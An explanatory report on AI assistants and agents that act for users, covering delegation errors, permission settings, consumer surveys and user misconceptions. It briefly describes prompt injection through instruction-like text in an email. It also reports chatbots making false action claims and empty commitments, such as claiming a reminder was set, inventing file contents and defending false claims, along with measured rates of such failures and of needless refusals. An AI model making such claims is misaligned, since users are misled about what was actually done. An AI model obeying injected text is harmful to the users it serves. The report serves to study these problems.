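# When users expect a chatbot to act for them: expectations, permission and risk

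## What changes when a chatbot can act

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict the words likely to follow a given passage. Such a model produces only text. If a user asks for an email to the landlord about a leaking tap, the model writes a draft, which the user still has to copy into a mail program, address and send.

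Over the past few years, developers have linked these models to other software, so that some of what a model writes triggers an action, such as sending a message from the user's account or charging a card. An agent is a model that works through a task in several such steps, using the result of each step in the next, though the industry uses the word loosely. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, called it "notoriously vague" and quoted Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, who defined agents as AI systems that "can do work for you independently".

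Delegation means giving an agent a task along with the authority to carry it out. Users keep that authority when they ask a chatbot to draft an email, but give it up, at least for that email, when they ask the chatbot to send it.

### One request, two kinds of assistant

Suppose a user types "Move my dentist appointment to Thursday" into a chatbot that can only write. The chatbot has no access to the user's calendar or mail, so it can only draft a short message to the dental practice, with blanks or guesses for the name and the current appointment date. The user fills in the blanks, looks up the practice's address and sends the message. The receptionist answers that Thursday at ten is free. The user accepts and changes the calendar by hand.

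The same sentence could instead go to an agent with calendar and email access. Before the conversation starts, the developer's software gives the model a list of tools. Each entry is text giving the tool's name, its purpose and the details it needs. A tool for sending mail, for example, needs a recipient, a subject and a body. The model processes this list together with the user's request, and the task then runs roughly as follows.

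1. The model produces a tool call, which is structured text that other software can execute. Here it might read `find_events(search="dentist")`. At this point nothing outside the conversation has changed.
2. The software around the model recognises the call, checks its form and, if the product has such rules, checks whether the user's settings allow it. It then passes the query to the calendar service, using the access that the user granted.
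3. The calendar service returns an entry, "Dentist, Tuesday 14:00", and the software adds this result to the text that the model takes as input.
4. The model continues from the longer text. It produces a second call, which searches the mailbox for the practice's address, and then a third, which sends an email asking for Thursday.
5. Once the practice has replied, a fourth call moves the calendar entry. The model then produces an ordinary sentence for the user, such as "Your appointment is now on Thursday at 10:00". That sentence contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

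A developer can make the software pause before it executes a call. It can hold the third call, show the user the email and wait for approval, which is called a confirmation step. The loop is also vulnerable because the model receives tool results as text, in the same stream as the user's own words. An email in the mailbox may contain a sentence that looks like an instruction, and if the model treats it as one, a prompt injection has succeeded. The model also generates the closing message to the user, which can be wrong about what the software did.

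Many services have no interface that programs can use directly. If the practice takes bookings only through its website, the agent has to use the page as a patient would. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a model trained to use the buttons, menus and text fields that people see on a screen. The loop stays the same, except that the calls are clicks and keystrokes and the result is a new view of the page.

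### Errors that the user can no longer catch

Both assistants can misread the request, often in the same ways. The table shows what six errors lead to in each case, assuming the agent does not stop for approval.

| Error | Chatbot that only writes | Agent with calendar and email access |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong appointment (a child's check-up) | The user sees it while completing the draft | The practice has already received a request about the child |
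| Wrong Thursday (this week or next) | The user can correct the date before sending | The practice may have booked the wrong date |
| Wrong recipient (a former dentist in old mail) | The user chooses the address | A practice the user has left has received the message |
| Tuesday given up before Thursday is certain | The wording of the draft shows it | Another patient may have taken the Tuesday slot |
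| Calendar entry moved, practice never asked | Cannot arise from the chatbot, which has no access to the calendar | The calendar shows Thursday and the practice expects the user on Tuesday |
| Clash with another engagement on Thursday | The user has to remember it | The agent can find it, if it reads Thursday's entries |

Unlike the other rows, the last row is a fair point in favor of agents, since access to the calendar supplies facts that a chatbot without it can only guess at. A draft is also an imperfect safeguard, because people skim. But a chatbot that only writes leaves each action to the user, who checks the date and the address while typing them in. When an agent takes over the typing, those checks are lost unless the developer or the user restores them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* notes that a misunderstood prompt gets a bad answer from ChatGPT but carries higher stakes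 in an agent with access to apps and a browser.

The fifth error is easy to miss because the user's request is ambiguous. A dentist appointment is recorded in both the patient's calendar and the practice's book, and "move" could refer to either. A human secretary would know that the appointment has to be changed in the practice's book. An agent that edits only the calendar and reports success has followed the wording of the request but left the user without an appointment on Thursday.

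### Scope, reversibility, visibility and stakes

These errors are not equally bad. Four properties of an action account for most of the difference.

The scope of a request is the set of actions it permits. "Move my dentist appointment to Thursday" plainly permits reading the calendar and writing to the practice. It does not permit cancelling Thursday's lunch with a friend to make room. It is debatable whether it permits accepting Friday if Thursday is full. Scope is usually much narrower than the agent's access. For example, an agent that can send mail for the user can technically write to anyone about anything.

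An action is reversible if someone can easily undo it. The user can move the calendar entry back in a second, but can get the Tuesday slot back only if the practice hasn't filled it, so the same action may be reversible at nine in the morning and irreversible by noon.

An externally visible action is one whose result other people see. The email to the practice is visible and the edit to a private calendar is not, though if the entry has other participants, the calendar service may notify them of the change. Visible actions are often irreversible, because an email can't be taken back once the receptionist has read it. But an action can also be irreversible without being visible, such as permanently deleting the only copy of a private note.

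The stakes of an action are the amount of harm that follows if it is wrong. Losing a dental appointment means a few weeks' wait if it was for a routine cleaning, but pain and possibly worse if it was for an infected tooth. The tool call may be identical in both cases, so a list of "safe" and "dangerous" tools can only be a rough guide to when an agent should stop.

### The user's expectations as part of the definition

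Employers expect a human assistant to use common sense as well as follow the literal words of a request. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) builds this into its definition of an AI assistant, which is an artificial agent with a natural language interface whose function is to "plan and execute sequences of actions" on the user's behalf, in one or more domains, and "in line with the user's expectations".

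Gabriel and colleagues define an agent as something that can perceive and act on an environment in a goal-directed and autonomous way, and they do not claim that it has beliefs or desires. An assistant acts on the user's behalf with what they call bounded autonomy, meaning that it may plan and act within the user's goals but should not set goals of its own. Their definition is functional, so it describes what the designers intend the system to do, regardless of how well the system does it. In their example, an assistant sends an email in a way that the user did not expect. Their definition classes the system as a malfunctioning assistant, whereas a definition based on capability would imply that it was not an assistant at all.

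Satisfying the clause about expectations takes more than obedience. On their account, an assistant does so by choosing actions that won't surprise the user, which requires estimating which ways of doing the task the user would think likely. Consistent, predictable behaviour helps, as does checking in before any step the user may not foresee. Their example is a restaurant booking, in which the assistant asks about cuisine, place and time, checks the calendar for conflicts, searches the web, presents options and only then fills in the restaurant's form.

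Surprise is a difficult standard to use because it depends on what the user believes. The same email to the practice could shock a user who expected the agent only to edit the calendar and dismay another who expected it to telephone. Gabriel and colleagues partly allow for this. They expect norms to shift as users learn what their assistants can do, and they count the interests of developers and society as well as the user's expectations. But their definition still relies on users' beliefs, which may be mistaken.

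### From Siri to Muse

Assistants that act are older than large language models. Apple introduced Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, and it could set an alarm or send a text message on a spoken command. Siri and Amazon's Alexa sorted each request into one of a set of known types, so they could do only what their programmers had prepared them for. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, which let the chatbot use outside services such as travel and shopping sites. In October 2024 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, demonstrated "computer use", in which the model operates a computer through its screen and so does not need a special connection to each service.

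OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent that types, clicks and scrolls in its own browser, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). At first, only US subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use it. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI built it into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presents this as the first time users could ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web. Peter Steinberger's OpenClaw, an open-source agent from outside the large companies, spread quickly in early 2026. People run it on their own machines and instruct it through messaging apps. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), it can act across a user's apps and files and work on a project for hours.

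In the autumn of 2026, such agents became a mass-market product. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, free for most uses. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower of about 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks. OpenAI announced its competitor, Dots, on 29 September, at first for subscribers to some of its more expensive plans. Both run in the cloud and keep working after the user closes the app. Muse can fill out forms, book travel and negotiate on a person's behalf, for instance to get a higher price for a car, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). A Dot can connect to over 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement.

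Dots can also look for work that nobody has assigned. One early tester's Dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved it. Scope is harder to determine in such cases because the user has made no request that shows what they permit. OpenAI addresses this by limiting what a Dot can do while it searches in the background. Tom's Guide reports that it can read from the connected apps but cannot send messages, change anything in the apps or control the browser.

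These products request wide access to email, calendars, shopping accounts, stored passwords and payment methods, and they work best when they have it. Both companies say that the agent can use a saved password without the model seeing it. Permissions have become more specific. A Muse user can let the agent read email but not send it, in which case it could find the dentist's address but would have to leave the writing to the user. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (November 2026) adds that every purchase needs new approval, while for other tasks the user can let Muse proceed without asking each time and choose how long that permission lasts. It also says that Muse will show the user an email and wait before sending it, but it is unclear whether a standing permission can switch that off.

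ChatGPT agent, released fourteen months before Dots, gave users less choice over what it could do. Its connections to apps such as Gmail were read-only, and before it could act on those sites, the user had to take over the browser and log in. The user had to actively supervise it when it sent an email, and OpenAI had trained the model to refuse bank transfers. With Dots, the user writes rules that set which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take, though the user must always do a few tasks, such as changing a password. An automatic review also checks actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information against the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. Muse has a similar check by a second agent, the Sentinel, which runs separately and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet.

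Users now make more of the decision about when an agent stops in a settings menu, once and in advance, perhaps without a particular email or sale in mind. Mint reported in October 2026 that a reviewer's Muse agent had accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and given the buyer his address. He realised only later that he had chosen "Always" when it asked for permission.

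## What people want an assistant to do, and how much authority they would give it

The reviewer whose Muse agent sold his keyboard wanted help with the sale, but did not realise how much he had authorised. Reports on public opinion often fail to distinguish wanting an assistant that acts from authorising it to act. People can say they want such an assistant without committing to anything, whereas authorising it means accepting that it may take a certain action, perhaps without asking again. Neither means they have actually delegated a task. A person might like the idea of an agent that does the weekly shopping, but refuse to give it a card number and keep doing the shopping themselves.

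Researchers have studied what people want from an assistant mostly by asking them to imagine future ones. Evidence on how much authority people would give an assistant comes mostly from polls about shopping and money. There is much less evidence on what people do when they can either hand over a task or do it themselves.

### Dialogues with a perfect assistant

People find it hard to describe in the abstract a product that does not exist, so in *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants*, Völkel, Buschek and colleagues (2021) asked 205 people to write scripts. The participants, all native speakers of British English recruited online, imagined living in a smart home with a voice assistant that had no technical limits. They wrote both sides of the conversation for eight everyday situations based on common uses of Google's and Amazon's smart speakers,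 such as finding film times at the local cinema or getting up for an early meeting. For a ninth dialogue, they chose the situation themselves. Together they wrote 1,835 dialogues, averaging about 44 words each.

About 22% of the dialogues were purely functional: the user gives a command, the assistant carries it out or answers, and the conversation ends. Dialogues with a "thank you" or a joke were excluded from this group, so the other 78% do not necessarily show a wish for an assistant with initiative. The figures on particular behaviours are more informative. Some 83% of participants wrote at least one dialogue in which the assistant proposed a next step the user had not asked for. Such proposals appeared in 45% of the dialogues about the early alarm and 41% of those about the cinema. At least once, 58.5% of participants gave the assistant personal knowledge of the user, for example of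 their diary or their taste in music.

The dialogues also show conduct expectations, or how users expect an assistant to behave during a task, including when it should stop or ask. In most of Völkel and colleagues' examples of an assistant thinking ahead, it phrases its idea as a question. For example, it finds a Saturday showing and offers to book it, or notes that the morning will be cold and offers to turn the heating on earlier. The imagined users sometimes said no. When one told the assistant that the neighbours found the music too loud, it suggested finding a new home. The user dismissed this as unrealistic but accepted its next proposal, a search for headphones. So these participants wanted the assistant to take initiative by making good suggestions, but they often left the decision to the user.

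Only 16% of participants imagined the assistant carrying out, without detailed instructions, a task that could do social or professional damage if it went wrong. In one participant's example, a parent asks the assistant to email their daughter's college and find out why it never provided the reading aids it had promised for her dyslexia. The parent leaves the wording to the assistant. Most such tasks came from the situation that participants invented themselves. In the eight fixed situations, a mistake such as playing the wrong song would do little damage, so the study may understate how many people would like to delegate sensitive tasks.

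A larger limitation of the method is that participants imagined a perfect assistant, which never misreads a request, so they could enjoy the benefits of delegation without thinking about the risks. In a third of the dialogues the assistant either spoke first or responded without the user calling its name, which implies that it was always listening. Earlier research had found people uneasy about constant listening, and Völkel and colleagues suggest that their participants may not have thought about privacy while writing. They also expect people's visions to change once they have used such an assistant.

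### Which tasks come to mind

*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) covered more of life than studies of smart-home voice assistants do. Its 295 participants in the United States, recruited to represent different age and ethnic groups, listed tasks for two imaginary technologies. One resembled the chatbots of the time. The other was set five to ten years in the future, had expert knowledge and could connect to the internet and other devices.

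Participants listed 992 tasks for the future technology. The researchers, with help from the language model GPT-4, classified 22.1% of them as everyday task automation, 10.5% as medical and 9.7% as education. These are shares of tasks, not of participants. For the present-day technology, the medical share was about half as large (4.9%) and the education share was slightly higher (11.1%).

Only some of this concerns assistants that act. Participants named tasks that the technology "could assist or automate", which covers giving advice as well as doing the job, and "could" does not mean "should". A chatbot that only writes can summarize important emails, one of the quoted examples of everyday automation, and teach a participant to code, one of the educational examples. Mun and colleagues then had each participant pick a task and think through its benefits and harms, after which 83% said that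 developers should build AI for that task. Asked what would happen if the technology did the job badly, however, almost a quarter mentioned physical harm. People therefore imagine using AI in areas where they would have good reason to be careful about how much authority they give it.

### Polls on letting an agent buy

Most polls about how much authority people would give an assistant concern purchases, probably because businesses want to know the answer. The largest is by Accenture, a consultancy that advises retailers on AI, and its results appear in *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026). ConsumerAffairs covered a survey by the marketing agency Croud, and The Paypers covered one by SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention. *Half of consumers mistrust AI agents with card details* (Salivio, 2026) describes another, commissioned by the payments firm Ecommpay. The market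 research company Forrester summarised its own survey in *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*. Consumer Reports, the non-profit consumer organisation behind the *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), has the least commercial interest in the answer.

| Survey | Sample and date | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croud, in ConsumerAffairs | Over 2,000 US consumers, dates not disclosed | AI purchasing something without approval for the individual transaction | 69% would allow it |
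| Accenture, in Wright and colleagues | 25,590 people in 16 countries, January 2026 | An agent choosing what to buy within limits such as a budget, with the person's approval before payment | 32% would allow it |
| Accenture, same survey | As above | An agent starting and completing purchases by itself within set limits | 9% would allow it |
| Consumer Reports | 4,073 US adults, September and October 2025 | An agent buying routine products when it notices that they are running low, "without needing your approval each time" | 64% uncomfortable |
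| Forrester | Online adults in the US, UK and Canada, April | An agent completing a purchase and paying autonomously | About 75% uncomfortable |
| SEON, in The Paypers | 2,026 US adults, October 2026 | An agent using the person's card details for a purchase they requested | 50% uncomfortable |
| Ecommpay, in Salivio | 1,750 consumers in five European countries, reported June 2026 | An agent completing purchases with the person's approval | 13.9% wanted it |

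Croud's 69% and Accenture's 9% both concern purchases that nobody approves one by one. Much of the gap between them may come from the word "something", since a person who would let AI reorder dishwasher tablets and nothing else can truthfully say yes to Croud. Totals of this kind grow quickly when a survey covers several categories. If it lists five and each appeals to only 20% of people, between 20% and 100% will accept at least one, depending on how far the groups overlap. ConsumerAffairs reports that half of Croud's respondents would let AI buy in at least three categories, which suggests that Croud asked about categories separately.

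The type of purchase also matters, but not enough to explain the gap. In Accenture's survey, openness to autonomous purchasing was highest for recurring services such as insurance and phone contracts, at 12.5%. For the other four types of purchase, which included groceries, fashion and travel, it was between 7.0% and 8.6%. Accenture also interviewed a participant in Hong Kong who was happy for an agent to buy detergent and rice but wanted to choose hotel rooms and airline seats personally. People like this would count as willing in a survey about letting an agent buy "something", but not in one about travel.

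The answers a survey offers also affect the result. Accenture asked people whether they would handle each step of a purchase themselves, work on it with the agent, let the agent do it subject to their approval, or leave it entirely to the agent. Someone who leans towards delegating but wants final approval can choose the third option. If the question offered only yes or no, the same person might well say yes.

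The 32% in Accenture's survey would let an agent decide what to buy, but Accenture adds on its website that they would do so only if they made the payment themselves. The agent would choose a holiday within the budget, and the user would review it and pay. Ecommpay's figure is lower, at 13.9%, although it also concerns purchases with approval. This is probably because Ecommpay asked what people wanted, whereas Accenture asked what they would let an agent do, and people often accept products they never wanted.

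Sponsors influence these numbers mainly through the questions they ask and the results they put first. Accenture opens its report with the finding that 74% of people would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them. The large majority of the same people were unwilling to let an agent buy autonomously. These answers are compatible because someone who would let neither a friend nor a machine shop for them can still trust one more than the other. Croud works for brands that hope to reach customers through AI, and ConsumerAffairs cautioned that the company had commissioned the survey and announced its results without giving field dates or a margin of error. SEON has the opposite incentive because it sells fraud prevention to worried businesses.

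### The independent poll

The Consumer Reports survey deserves more weight than the others, partly because of its sample. The research institute NORC at the University of Chicago ran the survey on its panel of randomly selected US households. Many online polls rely on volunteers, who may be more comfortable with technology than average. NORC interviewed 231 participants by phone, which brought in people without internet access. The margin of error for the whole sample was about two percentage points.

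In the Consumer Reports survey, 25% of respondents were somewhat uncomfortable with an agent making routine purchases without approval each time, 39% were very uncomfortable and 12% were unsure. Roughly a quarter were comfortable, compared with Croud's 69% in the same country. Consumer Reports asked about a more autonomous agent than some of the other surveys did, one that buys when it notices a need rather than when the user requests something. The question also came late in a survey on finance, after questions about errors, bias and misuse of data, which may have made respondents more wary. Even so, these differences alone seem unlikely to explain the gap between a quarter and a clear majority.

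Opinion on the other financial tasks varied with the stakes. Most respondents (74%) were uncomfortable with an agent that applies for a loan or credit card when it decides they might need more credit. The task people accepted most readily was moving money between their own accounts to avoid a fee, a transfer they could usually reverse, but only 32% were comfortable with it. In an earlier question about AI run by financial companies, 62% were comfortable with a system that flags possible fraud and freezes the account if necessary, but only 35% with a chatbot that can get into the account and fix a billing problem. Freezing an account is disruptive if the system is wrong, but people seem to accept it because it protects their money, so discomfort is not simply a reaction to software that acts.

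Consumer Reports also asked what would make people more comfortable with agents that make financial decisions for them. The most popular answers were being able to reach a human who can override the agent (47%), approving each action in advance (45%), being fully reimbursed for mistakes (44%) and being able to undo actions easily (43%). A quarter said nothing would. SEON's respondents had similar priorities a year later, with 50% naming human support when something goes wrong and 42% the ability to reverse mistakes.

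The 64% who were uncomfortable in 2025 and SEON's 50% in October 2026 don't show that Americans are getting used to agents, because the questions differ too much to compare. SEON described a purchase that the user had asked for, and asked about the card details rather than about approval. Discomfort in SEON's survey differed widely between generations, from 65% of baby boomers to 34% of millennials. Generation Z, the youngest group, was more cautious than the millennials, at 47%.

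### Authority outside shopping

Agents can do many tasks without access to a user's money, but polls cover these less. Accenture found that 74% of people would have an agent carry out a specific task on their instruction, such as returning shoes, renewing a subscription or pursuing a complaint. People were most willing to hand over the negotiation and after-sale steps of a purchase. But only about a quarter of those who used generative AI at least weekly wanted it to help manage real-life interactions, which included communicating on their behalf.

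Access is another obstacle, because even a modest task may require a lot of it. An agent cannot move a dentist appointment, for example, without seeing the calendar. In SEON's survey, 34% of respondents would give an agent access to their calendar, 15% would share financial information, and 32% would share nothing at all. Many people who would like an agent to move the appointment may therefore refuse the access it needs, at least when a survey asks about access alone. In practice, the request comes with a benefit they want, so they may answer differently.

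### How many people already delegate

Estimates of actual use vary even more than those of willingness. SEON reports that 68% of US adults use an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week. In an international survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY, 16% of people had used AI that acts on their behalf in the past six months (*As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?*, 2026). Differences between countries cannot plausibly explain the whole gap. Some people may well count a chatbot as an agent even if they only ask it for a recipe every week.

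Consumer Reports found direct evidence of such confusion. It asked people whether they had ever used a financial service in which AI made decisions or took actions for them without following fixed rules, and explained that preset automatic transfers did not count. Only 1% said yes, about 40 people in this sample, while 29% were unsure. Most of those who said yes went on to describe ordinary automation, such as overdraft protection, fraud alerts and automatic transfers. Only a few described something that might have qualified, such as an automated investment service. If people misclassify their own experience even after reading a definition, figures from questions that don't define the term deserve little trust.

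Companies' usage figures have a similar weakness. Amazon's shopping assistant can place an order automatically when a price falls to a level the customer has set, and the customer has 24 hours to cancel. According to ConsumerAffairs, Amazon says more than 250 million customers used the assistant in 2026. But the assistant also recommends and compares products, and the total does not separate people who asked it a question from people who let it buy.

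Records of conversations don't rely on people to describe their own behaviour. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) sorts users' requests in 1,193 public chatbot conversations into 57 types, one of which is "autonomous task completion". The paper groups this type with correcting errors, logical reasoning and calculation, so it should not be taken as a count of emails sent or tables booked. The analysis also ended in January 2025, the month OpenAI released Operator, so the requests went mainly to chatbots that could only write.

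### An experiment with a free choice

A better test is to let people choose between doing a task themselves and giving it to an assistant, and record what they do. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, did this with 73 undergraduates and a web application for managing posts, users and their permissions. Each participant worked through sixteen short tasks in a fixed order, such as editing a profile, finding and deleting a post or creating a user. One group, of 23, had only the ordinary buttons and forms. A second group, of 25, also had a chat assistant that could carry out the tasks, and were not told which to use. A third group, of 25, had the same assistant and were told to rely on it as much as possible.

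Even in the group with that instruction, participants made little use of the assistant overall, though some called on it for many tasks and others rarely or never. The instruction raised average use only modestly compared with the group that had a free choice. Across both groups, differences between participants accounted for about half of the variation in how often people used the assistant. Dizon and colleagues suspect that these differences reflect a general tendency to trust machines, but they did not measure it.

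Dizon and colleagues had expected people to use the assistant less as the possible damage grew. Instead, participants sent it slightly more messages for deletions than for updates, and the differences between types of task were not statistically significant. They call this result inconclusive, because a count of messages cannot distinguish a careless request from a careful one. The setting weakens the result further, because students lost nothing by deleting a post in an experimental application. Half of the people in this comparison had also been told to delegate, so only 25 participants chose freely.

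Delegating reduced participants' effort but did not make them noticeably faster. Those told to rely on the assistant clicked 5.7 times per task on average, compared with 10.0 for those who had only the pages. Average time per task was 47 seconds with the assistant and 48 without it, a difference well within chance. Typing a request, waiting and checking the outcome took about as long as doing the work by hand. Checking was also unusually easy, because the application opened the page that showed the change after most successful actions.

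Because their participants did not hold back from handing over destructive tasks such as deletions, Dizon and colleagues argue that designers should not count on users to limit themselves. They recommend previews, confirmation steps and easy undoing wherever an agent acts, with safeguards at least as strong as those a person would meet when doing the same task by hand.

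## Mistaken beliefs about what a chatbot can do or has done

Unlike the application in Dizon and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary chat often has no page that shows the user what has changed. The user then sees only the assistant's closing message, and the model can produce the same message whether or not anything changed.

Most software shows what it can do through its controls. A calendar with a "Remind me" button can set reminders, and a greyed-out button means the function is unavailable. A chatbot's text box accepts any request. A user can type "Remind me to pay the rent tomorrow", and the screen looks the same whether or not the chatbot has a scheduler. Even a chatbot without one may reply "Sure, I'll remind you tomorrow", because the model learned from text written by people, who often answer such requests that way. The user may not find out that no reminder was set until the rent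 is late.

Users also have to keep up with product changes. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of running Python code, which OpenAI introduced for GPT-4 in 2023 as an option for paying subscribers and later switched on by default. So whether a user was right to expect this feature depended on the date and their subscription. Some limits also change within a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, ChatGPT drops part of a conversation that grows too long for the model to process, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives.

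### Three different errors

A false capability belief is a user's mistaken belief about what the assistant can do. An empty commitment is an assistant's promise to do something later that it has no means of doing. A false action claim is an assistant's statement that it has done something it has not done. The user holds the belief, while the assistant makes the commitment or claim, so they can occur separately. For example, a user may know that an assistant can set reminders and still be told "Done" when no reminder was set.

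The definitions of the two faulty sentences come from *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026). They depend on which tools the assistant has and which calls it made, and the developer can look up both. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

If an assistant says "I've set your reminder" but no tool call created the reminder, it has made a false action claim, even if it has a working reminder tool that it did not use.

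To keep the promise "I'll email you when it's ready", an assistant needs a tool for sending email and something to start it again when the work is ready, because a basic chatbot runs only when the user writes. If either is missing, the promise is an empty commitment. If the assistant has both but makes no call to schedule the email, it has made what Tang and colleagues call an unanchored promise. By contrast, "Send me the file and I'll check it" needs no scheduling, because the user's next message starts the assistant again.

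If the user instead asks for a short story in which a lawyer tells her client, "I'll email you when it's ready", the same words are the lawyer's promise, and the assistant hasn't committed to sending an email. Nor does the assistant commit to anything when it drafts a letter containing a promise for the user to send.

### Requests to a chatbot that could only write

O'Brien and colleagues looked for false beliefs about a chatbot's capabilities in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in return for sharing their transcripts. To identify false beliefs, the researchers needed to know the chatbot's limits exactly. This one could not browse the web, run code, receive files, produce images or remember earlier conversations, so anyone who asked it to read a web page was asking for something it could not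 do.

The researchers took 11,429 English-language conversations containing Python code, used language models to flag possible misconceptions and checked the flagged conversations by hand. After they removed duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, 754 remained. In 450 of these, the user asked for something that required at least one of eight abilities the chatbot lacked.

| Ability the request presupposed | Conversations | Example | Share in which the assistant explicitly stated a limit |
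|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages and other online material | 221 | Use the documentation at this link | 25.3% |
| Calculating like a calculator | 85 | Work out an integral | 25.9% |
| Running code | 84 | Run the program and see if it works | 35.7% |
| Producing images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | Draw a picture of a function | 62.9% |
| Remembering earlier conversations | 8 | Repeat a message from a previous chat | Not reported |
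| Reaching the user's own computer | 7 | Copy the code to the clipboard | Not reported |
| Knowing about the newest software | 6 | Rewrite code for the latest version of a library | 0% |
| Clearing the conversation on command | 5 | "clear" | 0% |

A request is only indirect evidence that a user believed the chatbot could do what they asked. Some users may have been testing it, and others may have pasted in a homework assignment without considering which parts the chatbot could do. The counts are also minimums, since the first screening probably missed some cases.

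O'Brien and colleagues found that replies ranged from stating the limit to fabricating compliance. They identified explicit refusals by phrases such as "I cannot" and found them in 30.7% of the 450 conversations. Other replies attempted the task with a caveat. For example, when asked for a program to collect data from a particular website, the assistant sometimes invented the names of elements on the page and warned that the user might need to adapt them. It also did a different task instead, such as writing code for a chart when the user wanted the chart itself. Often it answered a sum without mentioning that it had no calculator, and the answer could well be right.

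In one of the fabricated replies, the user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days. The assistant answered that it had set the reminder for 2pm and would make sure to remind the user then, which is a false action claim followed by an empty commitment. Another user asked to see a log file whose location was only a placeholder in the assistant's example. The assistant explained this at first, but after repeated requests it invented the file's contents.

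Users seem to learn more from failures they can see. Of the internet addresses from which someone asked the chatbot to read online material, 18% sent such requests in more than one conversation. No address sent requests for images or other non-text output in more than one conversation. A chatbot that only writes can easily make up a summary of a web page, but a missing picture is obvious. O'Brien and colleagues note that people whose requests visibly failed may instead have stopped using the chatbot and so disappeared from the logs.

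Many chatbots can now browse, run code and make pictures, so some of these beliefs would be correct today. However, O'Brien and colleagues quote a technical report which found that o3, a later OpenAI model, still often claimed actions it had not taken and defended those claims when users challenged them. Asking a chatbot what it can do is therefore unreliable. The researchers recommend showing its abilities outside the conversation, perhaps with icons or a standard specification sheet, and marking commonly expected functions that are missing.

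### First encounters with agents

The label "agent" may tell users little about whether a product can act for them. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, collected 102 products that companies marketed as AI agents and sorted their advertised uses into three overlapping groups. Orchestration means operating other software for the user, creation means producing things such as slides or websites, and insight means finding and analysing information. The companies advertised information retrieval for 98 of the products, but automation for only 36 and direct control of other software for 18. The collection also included Netflix, for its recommendations.

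Shome and colleagues then watched 31 people in the United States use Operator and Manus, a similar agent with its own browser and files. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. Each did two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each, and described their thoughts while working. The three tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a short talk and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

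Many participants did not know what the agents could do or what they themselves were supposed to do. Operator repeatedly asked people making slides to press "Take Over" and sign in to Google Slides. One participant thought it was asking them to make the slides, when it needed only the login, and complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me". Some participants thought they had to hand over a task one step at a time, so they typed only the first step, which the agent treated as the whole task. Another expected to have to supply material for the slides and was pleased when the agent did the research itself.

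The lack of error messages also misled participants. During the study, 14 of the 31 ran into at least one technical failure, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot, and Operator usually froze without reporting the problem. Many participants did not notice that anything had gone wrong, while others blamed the website, their own computer's security settings or themselves.

Yet participants rated the agents highly, with average scores for each combination of agent and task ranging from 69.8 to 90.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Novelty may have raised the scores, and Shome and colleagues had chosen tasks the agents could do. Even so, the ratings suggest that users can be satisfied with an agent they don't understand. The study doesn't show how common each misunderstanding was, and the interviewer's questions when an agent got stuck may have led some participants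 to notice problems they would otherwise have missed.

### How often models make empty commitments

Few people in the old chat logs asked for anything to happen after the conversation ended, so Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 such requests. Users want a reminder, a warning when something changes, a call from a staff member, a document delivered later, or information remembered for next time.

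The researchers tested each model in five setups. One had no tools, and another had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass cases to human staff. All the tools were simulated, so no message reached anyone. The main results come from a version in which the model received no information about whether it would run again after its reply. Tang and colleagues say developers usually set up such assistants this way.

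They tested four fairly small models that anyone can download, and tested OpenAI's more capable GPT-6.1 Sol in a separate experiment. The table gives rounded results for an assistant with no special role. Failures are empty commitments, false action claims and unanchored promises. A needless refusal means the assistant declined a request it could have fulfilled.

| Model | Failures without tools | False action claims without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
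|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 38% | 9% | 17% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 7% | 8% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35% | 7% | 15% | 15% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 60% | 12% | 19% | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Without tools, the four smaller models failed in 45.9% of replies, making empty commitments in 37.2% and false action claims in 8.7%. In another 41.2%, the assistant honestly declined or explained how the user could get the result another way. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% and made no false action claims in its 5,860 replies across all conditions.

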